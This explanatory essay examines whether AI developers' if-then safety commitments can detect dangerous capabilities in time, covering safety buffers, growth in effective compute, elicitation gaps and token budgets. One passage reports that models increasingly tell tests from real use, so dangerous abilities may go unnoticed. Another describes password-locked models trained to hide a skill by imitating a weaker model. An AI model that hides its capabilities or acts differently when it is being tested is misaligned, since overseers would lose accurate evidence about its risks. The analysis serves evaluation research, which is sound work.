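# Will dangerous AI capabilities be noticed in time? The early-warning premise in developers' safety plans

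## What if-then commitments are and why they depend on timely warning

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will either have stated safeguards in place or stop work on the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first set of such promises in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published similar safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its staff helped devise the idea of if-then commitments. The policies differ considerably in detail, but most rely on the developer noticing a dangerous ability early enough to act.

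### One commitment in detail

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the first proposals and would join Anthropic in January 2025, wrote the standard introduction to the subject, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The paper is built around a single example. Few people have the skill to make a biological or chemical weapon, and very few of them would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that skill to anyone who could use the model.

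The "if" in Karnofsky's example is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance (more than 10 percent, say) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person he has in mind has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months available, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in a form that reliably keeps a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because a thief who has them can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

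The example depends on the remark about warning signs, because when Karnofsky wrote, nobody knew how to make a model refuse reliably. Users could get round refusals with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its own rules, and he saw no guarantee that researchers would solve the problem on any particular schedule. The developer was therefore promising safeguards that it still had to invent.

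A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the "then" in an if-then commitment. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses what developers could have used instead. Training computation is easy to measure, but better methods can now produce a risky model with less of it. An explicit limit on risk, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, would come closest to what people care about, and aviation regulators use such limits. But AI has no record of past accidents from which to estimate that probability. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, expects that developers will have to keep revising their thresholds because society is adapting to the models.

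### The case for promising in advance

Karnofsky's main argument is that people who disagree about AI can agree on an if-then commitment. Those who think the weapons capability is imminent expect the safeguards to follow soon, while those who think it is decades off, or a fantasy, expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, makes the same case from his experience as METR's policy director. He also thinks that without a commitment, executives tend to regard security and safety teams as nice to have but largely unrelated to the product, but with one, they can see that unfinished safety work might delay the next model, and they hire accordingly.

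Anthropic (2026) gives a similar account of its own reasoning in the post that introduced the third version of its policy. It wanted to force itself to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching models, and to draw other companies into a "race to the top". It also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. Two and a half years on, Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. The policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The hope about evidence had mostly failed, for reasons discussed below that bear directly on early warning. Anthropic has since turned its map from capabilities to safeguards into a recommendation for the whole industry, and *Responsible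 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, still opens with such recommendations.

Some of these benefits do not depend on warning. A company that hires security engineers because of a promise has gained something even if its tests turn out to be poor. Karnofsky now defends the original policies in roughly this way. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post of February 2026, he writes that their purpose was to create urgency, and that it never depended on the commitments being ironclad. That is a fair defence of having a policy, but it does not show whether a particular plan will have safeguards in place before a model can coach a novice through building a weapon. That depends on the warning coming in time.

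Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment piece that preparing for models that do not exist yet is inherently difficult, but thinks it may be necessary if dangerous capabilities could emerge rapidly while safeguards take a long time to develop. Those conditions make the commitments attractive, but they also make the timing hard, because a warning would have to come very early to be of any use.

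### Test, alert, response, threshold

Google DeepMind was unusually explicit about the need for timely warning when it announced its framework. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised tests that would alert the company when a model was approaching a critical level, run "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached".

In the weapons example, events have to happen in a particular order. The developer tests a model on the relevant biology, and the model scores above the alert threshold, a mark the developer set in advance below the capability threshold. This alert prompts engineers to build the filters and tighten security around the weights until both work. A stronger model becomes able to coach a novice all the way to a weapon only after these safeguards are in place. The early-warning premise is the assumption that a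 developer will detect an approaching capability threshold in time to act on it.

This kind of test, called an early-warning evaluation, gives notice because it is easier than the task the developer fears. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Researchers can run a version with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, but it is expensive and takes a long time. When Karnofsky surveyed the practice in 2024, developers mostly asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser, but one that does well might be, so the developer has to investigate further.

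The safety buffer is the gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold. Anthropic measures it in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. A developer that doubles its computation and also finds a way to get twice as much out of each unit has raised its effective compute 4x, the equivalent of using four times the computation with the old methods.

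Developers would need a much smaller buffer if they tested continuously. In a passage of its 2023 policy that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic explained why it did not. Companies train models in discrete sizes, and evaluating a model halfway through training takes effort. A serious evaluation is also slow, because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model (train it further for the task being tested) before they can see what it can do. Between tests, a model may therefore overshoot, passing a capability threshold before the developer has noticed or responded.

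In 2023, Anthropic's remedy was to test at every 4x increase in effective compute and to aim for a 6x buffer between the alert and the capability threshold. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert, training continues, and the next test comes after a further 4x increase. The new model is far past the alert but still a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) short of the threshold. Anthropic would then pause training and deployment unless the safeguards were ready. The pause allows a much smaller buffer, because the buffer has to cover only the gap between two tests and not the time needed to build safeguards while training continues. The calculation also assumes the buffer really is 6x, which Anthropic claimed only to have "aimed" for.

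### Keeping the promise and failing anyway

An if-then commitment depends on what a model can do, but a developer can act only on what it has found out. Suppose a company promises to test its models at every fourfold scale-up and to install weapons filters as soon as one passes the alert threshold. It runs every test on schedule, and when a model scores below the threshold, it releases the model without the filters. Some months later, a group of users gives the same model better instructions, more attempts and a set of tools, and gets it to do what the testers could not. The company has still kept its promise and would pass a compliance audit.

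The company argued that its model was safe because it could not do the dangerous thing, and its evidence was that the model had failed the tests. Painter calls this an "inability argument". Until the safeguards are in place, there is no other protection if the argument is wrong. In early 2025, Painter thought such arguments were getting harder to make for nearly every kind of danger, because researchers were running out of tasks that models failed.

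A plan can fail at three points, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

In the example above, the test misses the capability, either because the testers do not bring it out or because the model behaves differently under test. OpenAI acknowledges the first possibility in its framework, which, as METR quotes it, treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. The second has recently become more of a worry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. Testing more often does little to help if every test misses the capability for the same reason, and a promise to pause does little either, because nobody knows there is a reason to pause.

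In other cases the test is accurate but comes too late, and the model is already over the threshold when the developer gets the result. This can happen because capability grew faster between two tests than the plan allowed, or because the test itself is slow. Anthropic has experienced the second problem. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer support a claim that the risk was low. They did not show that the risk was high either, so the company supported a long trial in a real laboratory. According to Anthropic, the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Better tests are often slower, so a developer may have to accept a later result to get a more accurate one. Pausing after a late test can still keep the next model from being more dangerous, but the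 present model already exists, and somebody may already have stolen it or be using it.

Finally, a test may work and raise the alert while the model is still below the threshold, but the safeguards may take longer to build than the model takes to reach it. Filters against novices turned out to be feasible for Anthropic, but protecting weights against a major state's intelligence service is much harder. In February 2026 Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would call for that level of protection. He saw no plausible way to build it in time without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. Small developers may also lack the staff, and Painter mentions startups of fewer than 30 people that might have to take everyone off research to meet the security requirements.

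A late response is the failure that a pause can best fix, because the developer knows what is coming and can wait until the safeguards are ready. However, the developer may not choose to wait. Karnofsky wrote in the same post that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy alone. This is a forecast, but Karnofsky spent a year advising on how to carry out the best known of these policies.

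Response time also includes the time a company takes to decide that it needs to respond. Anthropic switched on its stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, by Karnofsky's account, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that required such evidence before acting would still have been waiting. Requiring it is tempting when a warning would trigger expensive measures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare the higher thresholds reached, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models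 lacked the capabilities in question.

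## How much margin a plan needs

The required margin is how far below the capability threshold the alert must be set for a plan's response to be ready in time. If a plan's safety buffer is smaller than this, the response will sometimes be late even if everyone does what they promised. Readers can calculate most of the required margin with simple arithmetic, using figures that a developer publishes or should be able to supply.

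Effective compute grows by multiplication. A developer whose effective compute rises 15x in a year gains about 2x in three months and about 4x in six. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so all the demands on a buffer fit into one sum:

log(buffer) ≥ g × (evaluation interval + testing time + response time) + log(elicitation gap) + log(later enhancements) + log(matching error)

g is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, and the times are in years. Raising the yearly growth factor to the power of the total time, then multiplying by the other three quantities, gives the same answer as a multiple.

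### What goes into the sum

The evaluation interval is the time between two full assessments. All of it counts because a model may fall just short of the alert threshold in one assessment and not be tested again until the next. Testing time is how long it takes to fine-tune the model, run the tests and agree on the result while training continues. Response time runs from the alert until the promised safeguards work. The growth rate multiplies all three because the model or its successor keeps getting stronger throughout.

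The other terms measure how much the developer underestimates the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got the model to do and what somebody could get it to do. A 5x gap means that the model can do what the testers would have expected from one with five times the effective compute. Later enhancements are gains that people find after the test, such as a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts). Anthropic's 2023 policy separated the two. It counted a model as dangerous if further training with the best techniques the company knew of at the time could make it dangerous for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. A buffer therefore has to cover techniques invented later, and published estimates of the gain from a single technique range from 5x to 30x.

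Matching error is a mistake in judging how far below the threshold a model is when its test score triggers an alert. Nobody can check that judgement directly, since no model at the threshold exists yet. If the real gap is smaller than the developer thought, the dangerous capability can arrive before the next scheduled evaluation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) illustrates this failure.

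Anthropic's 2023 procedure was better at catching tests that were too cautious than buffers that were too small. If an alert went off and the company decided that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and carry on. But it might discover that a buffer was too small only after a model had crossed the threshold. It would then lock down access to the weights and convene senior staff to decide whether to delete them.

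Suppose, for illustration, that a developer tests every three months, takes a month over each test and needs six months to get its safeguards working. At 15x a year, growth over those ten months comes to 9.6x. If the testers also miss a factor of 2, outsiders later add another 2x, and the alert is 1.5x closer to the threshold than the developer believes, multiplying these factors gives a required margin of about 57x.

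If the developer stops training when the alert sounds, response time drops out of the growth term and the required margin falls to about 15x. If it also halts training during each test, testing time drops out too, and the margin falls to about 12x. The evaluation interval always remains, because until the next test nobody knows there is a reason to stop. The elicitation gap and the matching error also remain.

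Gains from later enhancements can grow even while a developer pauses training to prepare safeguards. The pause freezes the weights, but if customers are already using the model or a thief has a copy, people will keep finding better ways to use it.

Anyone filling in these figures could count better methods twice by mistake. A released model no longer grows, so its buffer only has to cover the last three terms. A model still in training also needs the growth term, but that term already includes any technique the developer adds before the next test.

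### Anthropic's 2023 numbers in months

Anthropic plans to stop at the alert, so response time does not use any of its buffer. In the worst case, the 4x interval between evaluations leaves 1.5x of the 6x buffer for everything else.

Scheduling evaluations by effective compute has the advantage that the interval uses up 4x of the buffer however fast effective compute grows. But the remaining 1.5x also has to cover testing time, because Anthropic wanted training to continue during the evaluations. Effective compute rises 1.5x in about 1.8 months if it grows 15x a year (log 1.5 divided by log 15 is 0.15 of a year), and in about 1.4 months if it grows 30x a year.

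These figures spread the year's growth evenly, but a training run does not follow that average. A run that uses a fixed number of chips for 120 days has done two-thirds of its computing by day 80. Its cumulative compute then grows 1.5x in the last 40 days, whatever the industry's average growth rate.

Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. If a model grew steadily at 15x a year, a 4x increase would take about six months, so the three-month test would usually come first. The model would have grown only 2x between tests, leaving a 3x margin. The 4x rule matters most in a large new training run, where a model can grow that much in less than three months. Anthropic said it might test at every 2x for more dangerous levels, which would also leave a 3x margin.

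### How fast effective compute grows

The 15x figure combines a 5x yearly increase in training compute with a 3x gain from better methods. The 30x figure assumes the same increase in compute but a 6x gain from methods. The compute estimate is fairly secure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in the November 2026 edition of *Trends in AI* that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x.

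The gain from methods is much less certain. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected the available estimates, whose central figures mostly run from 3x to 20x a year. In it, Anson Ho guesses about 10x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists no later work that replaces that estimate. Combined with 5x from computation, Ho's best guess gives total growth of 50x a year, and his interval gives 10x to 250x. The 15x rate is now cautious only in the sense that it avoids overstating the problem, and even 30x is below his best guess.

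Other estimates are well below or above Ho's. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6x a year when the training data and model size stay the same. This leaves out better data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the overall progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls 16x to 60x a year. That may overstate what a leading developer gains, because part of catching up can come from training on a stronger model's outputs. As Ho points out, this does not help anyone reach a level that no model has yet reached.

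The table combines each estimate with 5x growth in computation. The last column shows how much of a buffer a six-month response would use up if training continued.

| Yearly gain from methods | Total yearly growth | Time to grow 1.5x | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (Gundlach) | 8x | 2.3 months | 2.8x |
| 3x | 15x | 1.8 months | 3.9x |
| 6x | 30x | 1.4 months | 5.5x |
| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 50x | 1.2 months | 7.1x |
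| 60x (MIRI's upper figure) | 300x | 0.9 months | 17x |

The disagreement matters much more to a developer that keeps training after the alert than to one that stops. Even at 8x a year, a developer that stops has little more than two months to finish its tests. For one that keeps training, a six-month response uses up more than a 6x buffer at Ho's best guess.

These rates are averages over past years, and the pace can change. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. Models without such training gained 6 points a year. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and found a further speedup. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models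 have grown 1.9x faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the change, and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research.

The finding has limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and that METR's staff disagreed on some points. The finding is also in benchmark points, not effective compute. If the two rise roughly in step, however, 1.9x faster progress turns 15x a year into about 170x. The 1.8 months then shrink to less than one, and a developer that takes six months to respond while training continues needs a margin of 13x instead of 3.9x. A buffer set in 2025 and left unchanged would now give a developer much less time to respond.

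### When the tests miss part of the ability

So far the 1.5x has had to cover only testing time. Suppose instead the tests take no time, but the testers miss a factor of 5.

A model scores just below Anthropic's alert, so the company believes it is 6x below the threshold. In fact it is 1.2x below (6 divided by 5). Training continues, and effective compute grows 4x before the next test, which sets off the alert. The company stops, as it promised, and believes the model is still 1.5x below the threshold (6 divided by 4), but it is already 3.3x past it (4 divided by 1.2). The test result would not reveal the mistake, because the company would expect the same score from a model that was still safe.

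Testing at every 2x would reduce the overshoot, but the model would still be 1.7x past the threshold at the next test. The buffer would have to be at least 20x to cover both a 4x interval and a 5x gap.

Anthropic planned for the possibility that its tests would miss something. If it discovered that a deployed model could in fact pass the tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing uses. It expected that "given the safety buffer" it would seldom have to withdraw the model. This is reasonable for a released model, since a model 1.2x below the threshold stays there until somebody enhances it. But Anthropic was also relying on the same 6x buffer to cover growth between tests, and it is not large enough for both.

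### Why covering the expected need is not enough

The sum uses a single number for each term, but a developer has at best a range. Suppose its best estimate of the required margin is 20x, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. There is then about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 10x and 40x.

A 20x buffer would be too small half the time, because half the curve lies above that best estimate. To be large enough in 95 percent of cases, the buffer has to be 1.645 standard deviations above it. Each standard deviation doubles the buffer, so it must be about 3.1 times as large (2^1.645), or a little over 60x. Covering 99 percent of cases takes about five times the best estimate, or about 100x.

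The factor of 2 is only an illustration. If the standard deviation were a factor of 3, covering 95 percent of cases would take a buffer about 6 times the best estimate. Even 95 percent may be too low a standard for a weapons capability. If developers together cross ten thresholds, and each crossing has an independent 5 percent chance of being noticed late, the chance that at least one is noticed late is about 40 percent.

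The main argument against simply choosing a very large buffer is that a developer that stops at every alert would hold back harmless models for a long time. At 15x growth a year, an alert set 60x below the threshold goes off about a year and a half early. A developer that expects such a long delay may be tempted to explain the alert away.

The size of the buffer also depends on whether errors in the terms are correlated. Suppose the elicitation gap, later enhancements and matching error each have a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the combined standard deviation is about a factor of 2 and covering 95 percent of cases takes a buffer 3.2 times the best estimate. If they are perfectly correlated, the combined standard deviation rises to a factor of 3.4 and the buffer has to be 7.4 times the best estimate.

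The estimates that make up a safety buffer are likely to be wrong together, because one new technique can affect several of them. For example, Ho's survey puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10x in effective compute on hard science and mathematics questions, which is more than an entire 6x buffer. Such a technique makes the next model stronger, so growth is faster than the developer assumed. If outsiders can apply it to models already in use, it also enhances those models after release, and testers who have not yet learned to use it will underestimate the model they are testing. It may also improve some skills much more than others, so that a test score no longer means what it used to.

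*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* raises the more basic objection that robust forecasts of future capabilities rest on unjustifiable assumptions. If that is right, no one can defend a factor of 2 or any other spread. The objection is strongest against the matching error, because developers have no model at the threshold to learn from. It is weaker against the other terms, because a developer chooses its evaluation interval, can time its tests and can track its growth. But the matching error multiplies everything else in the sum, so even estimating the other terms well gives only a minimum for the buffer.

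### Effective compute or months

The calculation treats a 4x increase in effective compute as equivalent whether it comes from more chips or better methods, which is only roughly true. The usual definition assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, so a method that halves the computation needed to train a small model also halves it for a large one.

Experiments show that some methods save more compute as models grow. Ho cites a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3x more efficient at 10^15 training operations and 26x more efficient at 3 × 10^16. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100x of an estimated 22,000x gain between 2012 and 2023 at small scales. They attribute much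 of the rest to methods that help more at larger scales. This is uncertain, because they extrapolate to a scale about 100,000 times larger than their largest experiments. But if they are right, a developer that measures a new method in a small trial and then uses it in a full-sized run will underestimate the growth in effective compute, and its 4x test will come late.

The way a developer measures effective compute can also hide capability gains. In 2023 Anthropic suggested tracking it by a model's loss on a test set, which measures how badly the model predicts text. That is sensible for the main training run, but later training can make a model much better at a task without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Counting raw computation would be worse. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further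 training of a smaller model. A schedule based on computation alone would not have triggered a new test for GPT-5.

Measuring the margin in months would avoid these problems. Months are also the natural unit for response time, since engineers need a certain number of weeks to build a filter however quickly the models improve. But a buffer in months depends on the pace of progress staying the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, explains why that assumption is dangerous. It expects no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computation and research effort rise gradually. It explicitly does not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, because AI may speed up its own development and leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react".

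On that view, effective compute is the safer unit for the buffer, but a plan still has to convert the buffer into months to know whether the safeguards will be ready. The same paper proposes scheduling their preparation based on forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold. Ho's 80 percent interval shows how uncertain such a forecast would be. A model 6x below the threshold would reach it in about nine months if methods improve 2x a year, and in about four if they improve 50x. Safeguards that take six months to build would be ready three months early in the first case and two months late in the second.

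## Whether tests draw out all that a model can do

The elicitation gap exists because a model's performance depends on its weights and also on the wording of the request, the tools it can use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that elicitation techniques improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. The upper end of that range is more than three times Anthropic's 6x buffer.

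### From refusals to transcripts

Much of the work in a good assessment is removing causes of failure that have nothing to do with ability. The most obvious is refusal, since developers train their public models to turn down dangerous requests and most tests score a refusal as a wrong answer. Testers therefore need a version that does not refuse. If they use the public one, they may mistake refusal for inability, and an attacker can often get past refusals with a jailbreak, fine-tuning or a stolen copy of the weights.

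*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examines which versions of their models developers had tested. Google's published results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, although Google let customers fine-tune the model on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it still refused. OpenAI did better, reporting results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Outside testers mostly had access only to the safeguarded versions. Those reports are more than a year old, but a term like "low-refusal" is still ambiguous when a developer doesn't report how often the model refused.

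A model that never refuses may still be poor at following instructions or using tools, so the testers have to fine-tune it. In its guidelines for this work, METR (2024) recommends training the model to follow instructions, use tools and work through a task over many steps. In a companion experiment, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, on 195 tasks such as repairing a faulty server or building a simple web service. With the same simple scaffold, the raw model completed 5 percent of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, after OpenAI's further training, completed 30 percent. That gain is about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold, so testing only the raw model would have underestimated GPT-4 by roughly a whole generation.

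METR says a scaffold should at least let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the results, and keep track of a task too long to fit in its working memory. If testers have several scaffolds, they should use whichever scores highest. A bad scaffold can easily make a model look less capable than it is. In METR's experiment, two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's own simple one with the same model.

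The choice of tools can also make a test unrealistic. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can find security flaws. A model with internet access may simply look up a published flaw, but a model without it lacks a tool that nearly every real attacker has.

The testers also have to decide how many attempts the model gets and how much text it may process in each. They usually set the text limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the limit is too low, the run stops while the model is still working, and the testers record a failure. The number of attempts should depend on the danger being tested, as the forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends. Someone writing malicious code can try again until it works, so a test for that danger should allow repeated attempts too.

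Finally, METR asks testers to read the transcripts of failed runs and sort the failures by cause. Some failures are spurious, meaning that a bug fix or a little training would remove them. For example, the software may have cut off part of the instructions, or the model may have submitted its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Testers should repair these runs or count them as successes. A wrong argument about a difficult technical point is a real failure. Testers should try to train it away on separate practice tasks, but count it in the score if it happens again in the final test. METR gives testers more discretion over habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out.

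If nobody reads the transcripts, every crash and misunderstanding counts as evidence that the model is safe. Sorting the failures leaves room for judgement, and a developer has an incentive to judge in its own favour. METR therefore treats it as a sign of gaming if excluding or repeating runs lowers the model's final score. METR had not tested the full procedure when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

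### Hiding a skill to see whether testers find it

Testers cannot normally check whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, because nobody knows its full ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models whose full ability they knew. They trained a capable model to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

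Fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of a model's skill at writing code or solving mathematics problems, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password.

The results were worse when the examples were poor. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the recovered skill on several tasks stayed far below the full level however many examples they used. They pointed out that this weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

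Testers without good examples may still be able to recognise a good answer. They can then let the model try many times and train it on the successful attempts. This recovered most of the hidden coding skill but did worse in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

A developer whose model is nearing a weapons threshold may lack good examples of the dangerous task, because few people could demonstrate it. The developer may also lack a quick way to recognise a good answer, since testers cannot check a weapon design by building it. If the model has surpassed the best human experts, nobody could supply the examples.

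The experiment was also easier than the real problem in some ways. The researchers had trained the strong model specifically for each task, so its skill may have taken less work to draw out than a natural one would. When they trained small models with the password from the start, unlocking them took 2 to 4 times as many examples. Tests on locked models also don't measure what better tools would add. A developer whose methods fail to unlock such a model should not trust them on a real one, but success is weaker evidence. METR suggests, but does not require, running a whole assessment on a password-locked model as a check.

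### How much a larger budget adds

In METR's GPT-4 experiment, scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, so a larger budget would have revealed little. Larger budgets now reveal more, at least for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

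McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work at AISI to other subjects. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than published tests usually allow. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the usual range where published budgets vary.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
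|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that scores on those two tests rise by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving at 50 million tokens.

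AISI also estimated how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of hacking task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. At the current frontier, the estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. Both horizons are rough. AISI says the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, and two of the newest models are nearly too capable for the suite to measure even with the smaller budget.

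Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones did. Over the past year, AISI's measured trend in time horizons has been about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at a smaller budget. If a developer keeps testing at the same small budget, its elicitation gap therefore grows with each model, and an allowance for the gap that was right for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

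Larger budgets help some models much more than others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget gave one model almost no improvement on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. On the same benchmark, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models stopped solving new tasks after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash kept solving them past 800. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared low and high reasoning budgets on 161 general tasks. The high budget raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.3 to 55.9 percent, but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8 to 60.2 percent. Because models differ this much on the same tasks, a plateau in one model is poor evidence that another has plateaued, so developers have to measure the effect of the budget separately for each model.

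Extra computing time seems to help most when a model can find out whether its answer is right. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A hacker gets feedback from the attack itself, which either works or fails, but a novice asking how to grow a pathogen gets none until the laboratory work succeeds or fails. Too little computing time is therefore probably a more serious flaw in a hacking test than in a test of biological advice.

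### What a failed test proves

If a model completes a dangerous task, the testers know it can, unless it had memorised the solution or the scoring was faulty. If it fails, they know only that it failed with the scaffold, budget and prompts they used, so the score is a lower bound on its ability.

A model's failure on a test may reveal little about what it can do. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could not complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" test, a simulated attack on a network that includes industrial control equipment. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version of the model later became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

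A lower bound on a model's ability is tight when the real ability is only slightly above it. Nobody can prove that a bound is tight, but several kinds of evidence can make it more likely.

The simplest sign that a test's token budget is large enough is a score that has stopped rising as the budget grows. Testers should also look at how the failed runs ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, more than nine in ten failed runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving much the same answer. On TerminalBench, more than a third of failed runs used up their tokens, so a larger budget might have let some of them succeed.

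Even when a model's score stops rising as its budget grows, the test may understate its ability, because the model may do better if the same budget is used differently. Giving a model one long run on HealthBench brought almost no improvement. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget among ten separate runs and counted the best answer, the success rate rose from 50 to 78 percent. That gain is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is best. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) suggests why long runs stall. It found that agents assigned to post-train other models used extra tokens on harder tasks to refine their original strategy when they needed a different one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that solutions were still improving at 100 million tokens, but that past a certain point starting over brought larger gains than continuing.

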